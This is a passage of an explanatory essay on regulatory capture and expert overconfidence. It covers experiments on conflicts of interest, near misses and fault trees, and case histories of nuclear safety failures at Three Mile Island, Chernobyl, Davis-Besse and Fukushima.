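Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether a conflict of interest can change what people believe as well as what they report. They gave 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules were ambiguous. They told half to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent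 for the others. The difference was modest and only just significant (p = 0.037), but nobody had paid the auditors to favour either side. The auditors also had reasons to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

People might approve a client's accounts only out of politeness. To measure private beliefs, Moore and colleagues put 112 people, mostly young adults, in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of an invented company and an agent for each side. Everyone read the same information. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a confidential estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the $14 million estimate from a panel of professors. On average, sellers' agents valued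 the company at $17.6 million and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

The agents knew that their role might have influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.1 million. Together, these amounts account for about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million.

It made no significant difference whether agents received a flat fee, a share of the client's gains or a chance of future work. In another experiment, with 112 new people, some agents never met their clients, while others chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. The bias appeared again ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), but closeness to the client had no significant effect. The agents were also too sure of themselves. In this experiment 57 per cent bet that they were within $1.5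 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 per cent were.

These results are the most direct experimental evidence that serving someone's interests can make people sincerely over-confident. They fit the idea of moral seduction. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes this as professionals not noticing how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Even agents on a flat fee were biased, which also supports Kwak's argument that regulators can side with an industry without bribes or hopes of a job.

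These results call for some caution because the agents had seen their clients' valuations before giving their own, and might have stuck close to those numbers whatever their role. Adjusting for the clients' numbers did not remove the effect, though. Three dollars may also be too little to make people think hard. The same team ran both agent experiments, so the second is not an independent replication.

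Bonuses for accuracy seem to have helped in Gujarat but did not remove the bias in the laboratory, most likely because the Gujarat auditors could find the right answer by taking a sample, whereas the laboratory agents had only their judgement. If so, better incentives can stop inspectors from hiding what they know but may do little to correct their honest misjudgements.

### Why a lucky escape feels like a success

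People can also become over-confident without a client to please. A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failed one or a near miss. The manager with the near miss was rated about the same as the successful one, and both were rated significantly higher than the one who failed.

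In another set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked people to choose between a safer and a riskier course of action. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. They did not necessarily think failure was less likely, but the same odds worried them less. This could partly explain the normalisation of deviance, since engineers may still quote the right failure rate after it has stopped alarming them.

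A small amount of reassurance can be reasonable. Suppose a flood reaches a plant's yard but stops short of the generators. An engineer had thought it equally likely that such floods reach the generators one time in five or one time in a hundred. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the worse figure is right becomes:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.99} \approx 0.45$$

Suppose an engineer thinks a flood has a 50 per cent chance of disabling a plant's generators, and lowers that estimate to 45 per cent after the generators survive one. If the flood also leads the engineer to expect one every 100 years instead of every 200, the overall risk to the generators has risen by about 80 per cent. The near miss should therefore leave the engineer more worried than before.

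Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found the same effect in decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, among people with varying real experience of the hazards. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, so the wording of an incident report could matter. The study replicated the earlier result, but two of its three authors had run the original experiments, and people were again responding to written scenarios.

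### What people miss in a fault tree

A reactor's safety analysis can also mislead by leaving something out. In the classic experiment, first published in 1978 in *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, such as a flat battery or a fuel problem, with a final branch for "all other problems". People estimated how often each branch would be the cause. With the full diagram, they attributed about 8 per cent of failures to "all other problems".

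Other people saw a diagram from which the researchers had removed several major branches. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so the share people assigned to that category should have risen to about 47 per cent, but it rose only to 14 per cent. Experienced car mechanics also underestimated this share.

People also judged a cause more important when the researchers split its branch of the diagram in two, although nothing about the car had changed. The applicant usually draws the fault trees in a reactor's safety analysis, so it could influence a reviewer's sense of the main dangers without making a false statement, and even unintentionally.

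Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found the same neglect of missing branches and tested three explanations. People might trust an official-looking diagram to be complete, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or fail to think of causes they are not shown. The last explanation had the broadest support, and confusion about the branches made the neglect worse. Reviewers might therefore reduce this neglect simply by writing their own list of possible accidents before they open the applicant's.

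Reactor analysts should do better than someone who looks at a diagram for a few minutes, because they work from checklists and past incidents for months or years, but even the Rasmussen team underestimated the risk of fire.

### Experts' ranges are too narrow

Analysts have too little data to estimate some numbers in a risk assessment, such as the height of a very rare flood, so they have to ask experts. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, describes expert judgement as the crucial resource in many cases with strict safety requirements. A careful analyst asks for a range as well as a best guess. If an expert gives many ranges and is 90 per cent sure of each, about 90 per cent of them should contain the true value.

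Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, tested for over-confidence using roughly 5,000 ranges that experts had given for quantities whose true values later became known. The data came from Roger Cooke and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, who had run panels of specialists for real clients. The experts answered questions from their own fields, so the results are more relevant to regulators than the usual tests of students on general knowledge. Lin and Bier found over-confidence, but its extent varied a lot between panels, experts and questions.

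Lin and Wang (2009), in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, used the same collection to measure how much too narrow the ranges were. They worked with 4,562 ranges from 203 experts on 27 panels, ten of which dealt with the spread or effects of radioactive material. If an expert's uncertainty follows a normal curve, a 90 per cent range of width $W$ implies an average error of about $0.24W$. They compared this with the errors the experts actually made:

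$$M = \frac{0.24 \times \text{average width of the ranges}}{\text{average distance from mid-range to the true value}}$$

A perfect score is 1. The average across the panels was 0.54, so the ranges were about half as wide as they should have been. Under a normal distribution, such narrow ranges would contain the true value roughly 63 per cent of the time instead of 90. Panels on office rents, option prices and radioactivity in food came fairly close to 1. A panel on the reliability of movable flood barriers did worst, with ranges about a seventh of the right width.

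Knowing more about a subject does not necessarily reduce over-confidence. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked computing professionals and students at a Californian university about both the computing industry and the university. People's best guesses were closer on the subject they knew, but they also gave narrower ranges, so their ranges excluded the correct answer about as often as on the less familiar subject.

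Regular feedback seems to help more. Weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who soon find out whether they were right, show little or no over-confidence, according to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. But feedback does not always prevent it. Economic forecasters also see their results, yet in 16,559 forecasts made since 1968 they were on average 53 per cent confident and right 23 per cent of the time, according to The Irish Times article *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). The New York Fed (2024) found that forecasters' stated uncertainty matched their errors for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not for longer ones. This is a reason to doubt estimates of what might happen once in 10,000 years.

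Experts' over-confidence also depends on how analysts ask the question. In one procedure, experts give a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, and then say how sure they are that the range contains the truth. In a study quoted in *How To Survey Confidence*, on Overcoming Bias, ranges produced this way and meant to contain the truth 80 per cent of the time did so 68 per cent of the time. The experts were still over-confident, but much less so than in earlier studies.

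### Can a regulator pick better experts?

To counter over-confidence, Cooke tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well. Lin and Bier's results supported this approach, because some experts were clearly better than others on the same panel. Lin and Wang were less hopeful because, on their measure, experts differed less than questions did, and chance mattered more than either. A good score on the test questions might therefore be partly luck.

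Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, used newer data from 49 panels with 530 experts to test whether experts' scores differ only by luck. About three-quarters of the experts failed a standard statistical test of accuracy. The researchers then shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts whose scores could differ only by chance. If the real experts' scores also differed only by chance, about two or three of the 49 panels should have had a higher average accuracy than 95 per cent of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Some experts are therefore better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least on questions that can be checked. Cooke invented the weighting method and so has an interest in its success, but the data are public.

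The NRC and the European Union used Cooke's method in nuclear safety work in the 1990s, so a regulator can measure its experts' over-confidence. But suitable test questions are hard to find, because an expert's skill at predicting how radioactive dust settles is little evidence that they can judge whether a tsunami could reach the generators.

### From the laboratory to the licensing office

The remedy from Gujarat should carry over best to routine inspections, where a second team can repeat a measurement such as a valve's leak rate. Nobody can measure a core damage frequency that way. Nuclear regulation already has some of Gujarat's reforms, because a utility cannot choose its inspector or set the inspector's pay. But the applicant writes the safety analysis before inspections begin, which is closer to the old Gujarat system. A former environment minister complained of the same arrangement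 in India's environmental assessments: "The person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report."

The laboratory tasks were short, and an agent who misjudged the invented company lost only a few dollars. A reviewer who misjudges a reactor could contribute to a disaster, which might make reviewers more careful but could also strengthen their wish to believe that a plant they have already approved is safe. The experiment on closeness is especially hard to apply, because finding no significant difference after a few minutes' talk about hobbies is weak evidence about an inspector who has worked alongside the same plant managers for years.

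Laboratory participants also mostly judged alone or in pairs, without the colleagues, written procedures and outside reviewers that a regulator has. A regulator could therefore catch individual mistakes, as John Ma tried to do with the AP1000's shield building. But reviewers, like back-up generators, can fail together from a common cause. If they learned the same list of credible accidents, they may all miss the same hazard.

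A regulator could test its own staff for bias towards industry. It could give reviewers a safety analysis with a few planted errors and missing hazards, tell half that it came from a vendor and the other half that it came from a critic of the project, and count what each group found. If reviewers missed more when they thought a vendor had written it, that would be evidence of bias. If both groups missed the same hazards, the problem would more likely be a shared blind spot.

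## Nuclear cases before 2011: emergency cooling, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Davis-Besse

Nobody seems to have tested a nuclear regulator with planted errors. The closest substitute is the record of how regulators and companies handled real warnings, which is unusually full for four cases: the American hearings on emergency cooling, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the corroded reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio. In each case, it helps to know what officials claimed, who had reason to doubt them, how far the warning got and what investigators blamed.

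### The emergency cooling hearings

Early reactor engineers trusted the containment building to hold whatever escaped from the reactor. By the mid-1960s, AEC research indicated that molten fuel could melt through the steel vessel and then erode the concrete floor beneath it. The claim that large reactors were safe therefore came to depend on the emergency core cooling system, the tanks and pumps that refill a reactor if its largest pipe breaks.

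The AEC was extremely confident this would be enough. In late 1971 its staff put the odds of a major core-damage accident at one in 100 million per reactor-year. Rasmussen's study, which began the next year, estimated that a core melt was 5,000 times as likely.

Engineers at the AEC's Idaho laboratory had already tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated model of a reactor. They drained the model and pumped in emergency water, but it ran straight out through the broken pipe. In a real reactor, the fuel rods might by then have been hot enough to collapse and block the flow, or to shatter when cold water finally reached them. The AEC at first kept the results quiet, thinking that more research might reverse them. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, describes the episode in *Safe Enough?*.

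Opponents of nuclear power used the uncertainty to challenge dozens of licences. To avoid arguing the same point at every plant, the AEC issued interim criteria in 1971 and opened a national hearing on them in January 1972. The criteria required applicants to show by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,300°F after a pipe break.

The hearing ran into 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Much of the most damaging evidence came from the AEC's own experts. Two AEC reviewers, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised in June 1971 that the calculations were not reliable enough to use for licensing reactors. Philip Rittenhouse, a researcher at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory, testified to similar doubts and named more than two dozen other specialists who shared them.

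In December 1973 the AEC lowered the limit to 2,200°F and tightened the rules for the calculations, but kept the same general approach. Indian Point 1, an older reactor near New York, had to close because the changes it needed were almost impossible to make.

The cooling system turned out to work better than the critics had feared. In December 1978 engineers in Idaho simulated the pipe break in a small working reactor, and the fuel stayed cooler than their models had predicted. But the AEC did not have this result in 1971, so its confidence in the system went well beyond the evidence it had at the time.

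The industry's contribution is harder to judge. Wellock reports that the industry's supporters in government steered AEC research away from meltdowns and towards proving that emergency cooling would work. This is evidence of influence, but the AEC also promoted reactors, so, as with Fermi 1, it had its own reasons for hiding bad news.

The doubts became public mainly because opponents could question the AEC's experts on the record. But both sides spent the months of hearings arguing about a break in the plant's largest pipe, and the later meltdown at Three Mile Island involved a much smaller leak.

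### Three Mile Island and the valve that had stuck before

At Three Mile Island in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the operators, who thought it had closed, cut back the emergency water. President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the operators had reduced the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and that the reactor leaked coolant for over two hours. If they had left the pumps alone, the fuel would have survived even with the valve open.

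The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. A high level there normally means the reactor has plenty of water, and their training had taught them not to let the tank fill up. But the open valve was at the top of the tank. As pressure fell, water in the reactor boiled, and the steam helped push water up into the tank, so the gauge rose while the reactor emptied. No instrument directly showed that the water was boiling. Over 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that recorded them fell more than two and a half hours behind.

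In September 1977 the same thing had happened at Davis-Besse, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A relief valve stuck open, the level in the tank rose as pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency water. They were lucky that the reactor was running at 9 per cent of full power, so its fuel gave off much less heat, and that somebody closed a back-up valve after about 20 minutes.

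At least three people saw the danger more than a year before Three Mile Island. A senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered if the reactor had been at full power. The engineer urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, analysed the misleading water level and sent the work to Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and its advisory committee. None of these organisations alerted the utilities.

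The engineer's memo stalled in a dispute between departments. Babcock & Wilcox's service staff worried that the proposed instructions could cause a different problem and asked another manager to settle the question, but they never got a clear answer. The commission called this a lack of "closure" and found the same habit at the NRC, where staff could label a problem "generic" if it affected several plants. An individual plant could then get its licence without solving the problem, and the NRC had no strict procedure for making sure anyone else solved it.

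Kemeny and the other commissioners mostly blamed the belief that plants were safe enough, which they wrote "grew into a conviction" after years without visible harm to any member of the public. Regulators had concentrated on huge pipe breaks and assumed that smaller leaks needed little study if a plant could survive a huge one. But a small leak develops slowly enough for people to intervene and make it worse. Roger Mattson, who ran the NRC's systems safety division, testified that his colleagues had thought of the operator as "a force for good". They believed that leaving operators out of the analysis made it more cautious.

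The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also made criticisms of the NRC that came closer to describing capture. It found traces of the AEC's old promotional attitude and said that the agency had "sometimes erred on the side of the industry's convenience". The NRC was reluctant to apply new standards to old plants, for example, and had waived a required test of radiation filters that then worked poorly in the accident. Emergency planning had a low priority, partly because officials trusted the reactors' safeguards and partly because they did not want to alarm the public. These examples show that the NRC was lenient, but not that companies had made it so, which Carpenter and Moss would require before calling it captured.

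More rules might not have helped. The commission thought the existing rules were so numerous and complicated that companies and regulators confused following them with being safe. This gives some support to the view that nuclear regulation is too strict, although the commission wanted better attention to safety, not less.

One of its findings is too strong. It said that, on the Rasmussen study's figures, an accident like this "should have been expected" in the roughly 400 reactor-years that American plants had run. That is reasonable for a small leak, but at the study's rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of melted fuel in that time was only about 2 per cent.

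In *TMI Lessons*, Devanney objects that official investigators treated the need for basic change as an axiom. The health effects partly support a calmer view. Only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while millions of curies stayed inside the plant, and one estimate put the expected number of extra cancer deaths among two million people at 0.7. But the accident cost at least $1 billion, and for days the people in charge did not know what state the reactor was in. The commissioners could not rule out a worse outcome if something else had gone wrong, and they based their case for change largely on that uncertainty.

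### Chernobyl's control rods

Babcock & Wilcox never decided what to do about its engineer's warning. The designers of the Chernobyl reactor went further by telling other plants about a dangerous flaw and saying they would correct it.

Chernobyl's RBMK reactors were a Soviet design in which water ran through tubes in a large block of graphite. When the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, the particles that keep the reaction going. In some conditions this sped up the reaction, which produced more steam. To stop the reactor, operators lowered in control rods that absorbed neutrons. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully.

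Most of the rods also had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod dropped, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so for the first few seconds an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction there. The effect was most dangerous when nearly all the rods were fully withdrawn before the shutdown.

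Engineers measured this in late 1983 while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl's Unit 4. That December the Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science behind the design, warned that the effect was extremely dangerous. In 1984 the chief designer told the other plants that he intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. The limit was never added to the operating rules, the changes he had promised to the rods were not made, and the matter seems to have been forgotten.

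On 26 April 1986 the staff of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor's power had fallen almost to zero, and they had pulled out most of the control rods to raise it, but it had reached only 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, and a later calculation found 8. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the shutdown button. Alarms for a power surge sounded three seconds later, and the reactor was soon destroyed.

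At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet officials put almost all the blame on the operators and did not mention the rods. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), then wrote the report attached to the IAEA's *Post-Accident Review Meeting* (1986). INSAG found the Soviet account plausible and relied heavily on it, but warned that some details would probably prove wrong.

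Outside analysts soon had trouble reproducing the power surge. Some suggested that the rods had contributed, and Soviet experts admitted the flaw in 1987. After two Soviet groups produced new reports, INSAG revised its conclusions in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7. Several of the supposed violations turned out not to be violations.

| What the operators did | INSAG's view in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
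|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | Forbidden | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Disconnected the emergency cooling | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, which they had |
| Blocked the automatic shutdown for a turbine stop | Removed a protection that would have saved the reactor | Required at low power, and the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
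| Left too few control rods in the core | A violation | A violation, but the operators did not know the main reason it was dangerous |

INSAG still called it reprehensible that the operators had changed the test on the spot with the reactor in a condition nobody had planned for, but it used the same word for the failure to correct a known flaw. It said only that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor" in the explosion.

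The 1983 warning led to nothing because, according to INSAG, there was apparently a widespread view that the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never occur. This was a clear case of over-confidence, because people accepted the physics and dismissed only the circumstances. Secrecy also played a part. In 1975 an accident at a reactor of the same type at Leningrad had damaged fuel and released radioactive material. Officials publicly blamed a manufacturing defect, although a government commission formed afterwards recognised problems in the design. Chernobyl's operators never learned the real causes.

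The Soviet commission whose report INSAG reprinted is inconsistent about what the designers believed. It says they were well aware of the possible dangers and points out that officials announced the main technical fixes less than six weeks after the accident. Elsewhere it says they had never calculated the consequences and did not understand that the flaws could lead to disaster. Each account may be true of different people. The speed of the announcement shows that the designers knew how to make the reactor safer, but not that they expected it to explode.

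The Soviet Union hardly had an independent regulator to capture. It had set up its nuclear safety committee only three years before the Chernobyl accident, within the same government structure that built and ran the plants. The authorities had approved Unit 4 even though its design broke several Soviet safety rules. Plant managers and staff also had incentives to put electricity production first. The nearest American equivalent was the AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but its opponents could challenge it at public hearings.

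Even the revised account came from people with interests to defend. Nikolai Shteynberg, who chaired the commission, had worked at Chernobyl for years. He told Nuclear Engineering International that the design bureau and the Kurchatov Institute had refused to give his investigators data recorded by the reactor's instruments. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test and gone to prison for it, argued in the same magazine that INSAG was still wrong to criticise the operators. INSAG faulted them for running the reactor with its incoming water almost at boiling point. Dyatlov replied that this was sometimes unavoidable and that the rules allowed it, a claim anyone with a copy of the rules could check.

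### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse came close to a serious accident again in 2002, and this time nobody could say that the United States lacked a separate regulator.

In 2001 inspectors found cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the lids of several American reactors. If a crack went far enough around a nozzle, the pressure inside the reactor could blow the nozzle out and open a large leak. On 3 August the NRC told operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, or explain why a later date would be safe. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, notes that cracks had already turned up at every other American plant like Davis-Besse.

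FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to keep the plant running until its planned refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut it down, but in late November 2001 they agreed that it could run until 16 February if the company took extra precautions.

When workers finally inspected the lid, they found cracks and a hole about the size of a football. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, and only a stainless-steel lining thinner than a finger was holding in the pressure. Jack Grobe of the NRC called it "unprecedented degradation in a critical barrier", the Ohio public broadcaster Ideastream (2002) reported. The NRC had already warned plants about acid corrosion in 1988.

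The NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, investigated the delay and reported in December 2002 that it was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also found that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although the legal test was only whether it had reasonable assurance of safety. The official in charge of reactor regulation had said that nobody could assure adequate protection at Davis-Besse without the inspection.

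Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, replied for all the commissioners and rejected almost all of the findings. He said the expert staff had agreed unanimously that the cracks posed no significant safety concern for those few weeks. The cracks workers later found were within the range the staff had predicted. He wrote that nobody at the NRC had known about the hole, so blaming the staff for it was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". He conceded only that the staff should have understood the company's precautions better and written down their reasons sooner.

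Meserve is right that the hole is poor evidence that the decision about cracks was wrong. The corrosion had been going on for years and the delay lasted only 47 days, so an inspection in December would have found much the same damage. But the finding on cost does not depend on the hole, because it concerns what the staff considered in November 2001, when reducing unnecessary burdens on companies was one of the agency's official goals. The staff's unanimous agreement does not settle whether cost influenced them, since people under pressure to reach a convenient answer can sincerely agree on it. Settling that would require knowing whether the same engineers would have accepted the same analysis if waiting had saved no one any money.

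The Davis-Besse decision is the best evidence of capture in the four cases. The NRC set a deadline, the company asked for a later one, and the agency agreed to a date about halfway between the two, for reasons that its own Inspector General thought were largely financial. But this is only one decision, and capture means a persistent tendency. The original deadline was also somewhat arbitrary, since the NRC chose it to give plants five months to arrange the work.

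The NRC's failure to find the corrosion had more to do with its dependence on FirstEnergy for information. In 2006 the company admitted that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the condition of the lid and earlier inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, concluded that the NRC should have discovered the problem anyway, but that its inspections and ratings of the plant had given it a false picture. The NRC had considered Davis-Besse a good performer and so had less reason to inspect it closely.

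### Warnings at plants that never failed

Inquiries are very good at finding out who knew what. Kemeny's staff took more than 150 formal depositions and gathered enough documents to fill 300 feet of shelves. Without that work, few people would know that the engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had written a memo.

They are much worse at showing how much a warning should have worried people at the time. As with the forgotten memorandum before Aberfan, that depends on how many similar warnings came to nothing. If each of the 72 power reactors operating in the United States in 1979 had ten unresolved warnings in its files, there would have been 720 in all, and investigators would have gone straight to the one that came true. Kemeny's commission did not examine the whole industry, and it made its main conclusion conditional on the organisations it had studied being typical.

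Every American plant similar to Davis-Besse had cracked nozzles, but none of the others turned out to have a hole like the one in its reactor lid. The cracks elsewhere were a good reason to expect cracks at Davis-Besse, but they were little help in predicting the corrosion. A stuck relief valve doesn't reliably predict the outcome either. One stuck open again at Davis-Besse in June 1985, during a night with twelve equipment failures, and operators had to run down to locked rooms in the basement to restart the pumps, as *Your Book Review* recounts. The fuel survived. Investigators who had only the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to study might think that a stuck valve usually melts a reactor.

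Ignoring some of the warnings still looks bad after allowing for hindsight. The memo about the relief valve described something that had already happened, people in three organisations had raised the same problem, and the remedy was little more than a letter to the utilities. At Chernobyl the chief designer had accepted that the flaw was real and proposed a limit on the rods, so he cannot have overlooked it among other warnings. The Soviet commission said the limit might not have been enough, but that does not excuse the failure to introduce it.

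The NRC has partly got round this problem by estimating, since 1979, how close incidents at all American plants came to damaging the core. The estimates include incidents that ended harmlessly, so analysts don't have to wait for a disaster to know which records to examine. They put the chance of core damage from Davis-Besse's condition in the year before its shutdown at about 6 in 1,000, 60 times the NRC's benchmark for a whole plant. However, these estimates use the same kind of models as other risk assessments, so they can miss the same hazards.

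Regulators can also look better in hindsight than they were. No large pipe broke at an American reactor in the early 1970s, so no presidential commission asked why the AEC had kept its test results quiet. Most of what is known about its experts' doubts comes from a licensing dispute that the AEC had been trying to contain.

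## Fukushima: what the inquiries found and how the accident was explained

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 15 metres high flooded the site and knocked out all but one of the diesel generators, and three reactors melted down. Four Japanese inquiries had reported on the accident by the end of July 2012, and the operator's engineers later testified in court. Their reports and testimony left an unusually detailed record of who knew about the tsunami risk and when.

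### Tsunami estimates from 3.1 to 15.7 metres

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the plant, originally designed it for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, about the height a wave from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a better method for calculating tsunami heights, and TEPCO raised its figure to 5.7 metres. According to the news report *TEPCO procrastinated even after tsunami threat shown*, the calculation covered only areas where tsunamis had started before, and nobody knew of one that had started off Fukushima. The new figure therefore relied on a historical record that was too short to rule out a tsunami starting there.

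In July 2002 the government's earthquake research headquarters published a forecast that contradicted this assumption. According to the forecast, an earthquake of about magnitude 8, of a kind that causes large tsunamis, could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO kept its 5.7-metre figure.

Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter of a private ten-year review of the accident, used court records to trace what happened next. In 2006 the government revised its earthquake guidelines, and the main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told operators to check their existing plants against them. The guidelines covered even very unlikely tsunamis if they were reasonably conceivable. Around December 2007 TEPCO's civil engineers decided they had to use the 2002 forecast. In spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary used it to calculate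 a wave of up to 15.7 metres.

The civil engineers began to study a breakwater and a seawall. On 31 July 2008 they met Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. He decided to send the forecast to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers for more research and to keep the old height until the results came back. Makoto Takao, who managed the tsunami work, testified that he "lost heart". A colleague expected the society to confirm that a large tsunami was possible, and their group manager thought Muto was buying time.

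The managers who resisted had little technical basis for doing so. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the department's second in command, told prosecutors that the 15.7-metre figure had made him uncomfortable and that protection against such a wave seemed unrealistic, but admitted that he had no particular scientific grounds. Masao Yoshida, who headed the department and later ran the plant during the accident, described himself as "almost an amateur" on tsunamis.

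In summer 2009 the civil engineers proposed a team drawn from several departments, because they knew about seawalls but not about pumps or switchgear. The manager responsible for equipment asked whether they really wanted busy manufacturers to design for an undetermined water level, and they had to concede the point. The level was undetermined only because Muto had sent the question out for study a year earlier.

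In 2008 TEPCO also received a draft paper on a great tsunami that struck the same coast in 869, and one of the researchers explained the work to NISA in February 2009, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. On 3 March 2011 TEPCO asked government officials to reword a new forecast so that it would not suggest such tsunamis had happened repeatedly. In their next draft, the officials wrote that there was too little data to tell. TEPCO maintains that it only wanted the text to be accurate. The company gave NISA the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March, four days before the tsunami hit the plant.

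Okuyama compares Muto's decision to the one made the night before the *Challenger* launch, when managers also overruled their engineers. Thiokol's managers had to decide within hours, but TEPCO had more than two and a half years to reverse Muto's decision.

### How likely TEPCO thought the wave was

TEPCO also had estimates of how often such waves would come, based on a survey of earthquake and tsunami specialists. Figures shown to Muto in 2008 put a wave above the design height at about once in 1,000 years, and one above the 10-metre ground level at once in tens of thousands of years. Over forty years of operation, the chance of at least one wave above the design height would be:

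$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\right)^{40} \approx 0.04$$

A wave slightly above the design height would stop the seawater pumps that carried away the reactors' heat. A wave that stayed a metre above ground level would cut off all power, including the batteries, and make a meltdown almost certain. Okuyama reports that some TEPCO engineers took this for granted. By the end of 2010 they may also have known of an estimate that a wave would rise above ground level slightly less than once in 10,000 years. That frequency is close to the American benchmark for core damage from all causes combined.

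The public saw very different numbers. In 2002 and 2004 TEPCO reported that the containments of Units 1 to 4 would fail 1.0 to 1.5 times in 100 million years. Those calculations left out earthquakes and tsunamis, so one omitted hazard may have been nearly 10,000 times as likely as the total published risk of containment failure. TEPCO replies that methods for assessing tsunami risk were still under development in 2011. It should therefore have given the tsunami estimate a wide margin of error rather than leaving it out of the total.

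Muto's wish for a second opinion is much easier to defend than doing nothing while the society deliberated. The calculation assumed an earthquake of a kind nobody had recorded off Fukushima, and a seawall would have been expensive. But TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors, raised air intakes or put spare power supplies on higher ground without first settling the exact height of the wave. The Japan Atomic Power Company, which runs a plant further down the coast at Tokai, waterproofed its buildings between December 2008 and September 2009 for 33 million yen, or roughly $350,000.

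Japanese courts have disagreed about whether TEPCO's former executives were responsible for the accident. The Tokyo District Court acquitted three of them of criminal negligence in 2019, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 2025 for the two who were still alive. A civil court in 2022 ordered former executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen, but an appeal court reversed that in 2025. It is also uncertain whether a seawall would have worked. The 15.7-metre estimate was close to the height of the flood, but the real earthquake was far larger than the modelled one and its tsunami struck the site along a broader front. Waterproofing would have depended less on predicting the tsunami accurately.

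### NAIIC's evidence of capture

TEPCO could wait because nobody made it act. The explanation of why nobody did came mainly from the National Diet of Japan Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), the first independent commission set up by Japan's parliament. Its ten members included two doctors, two lawyers, a seismologist, a journalist and a local resident. They and their staff interviewed more than 1,000 people.

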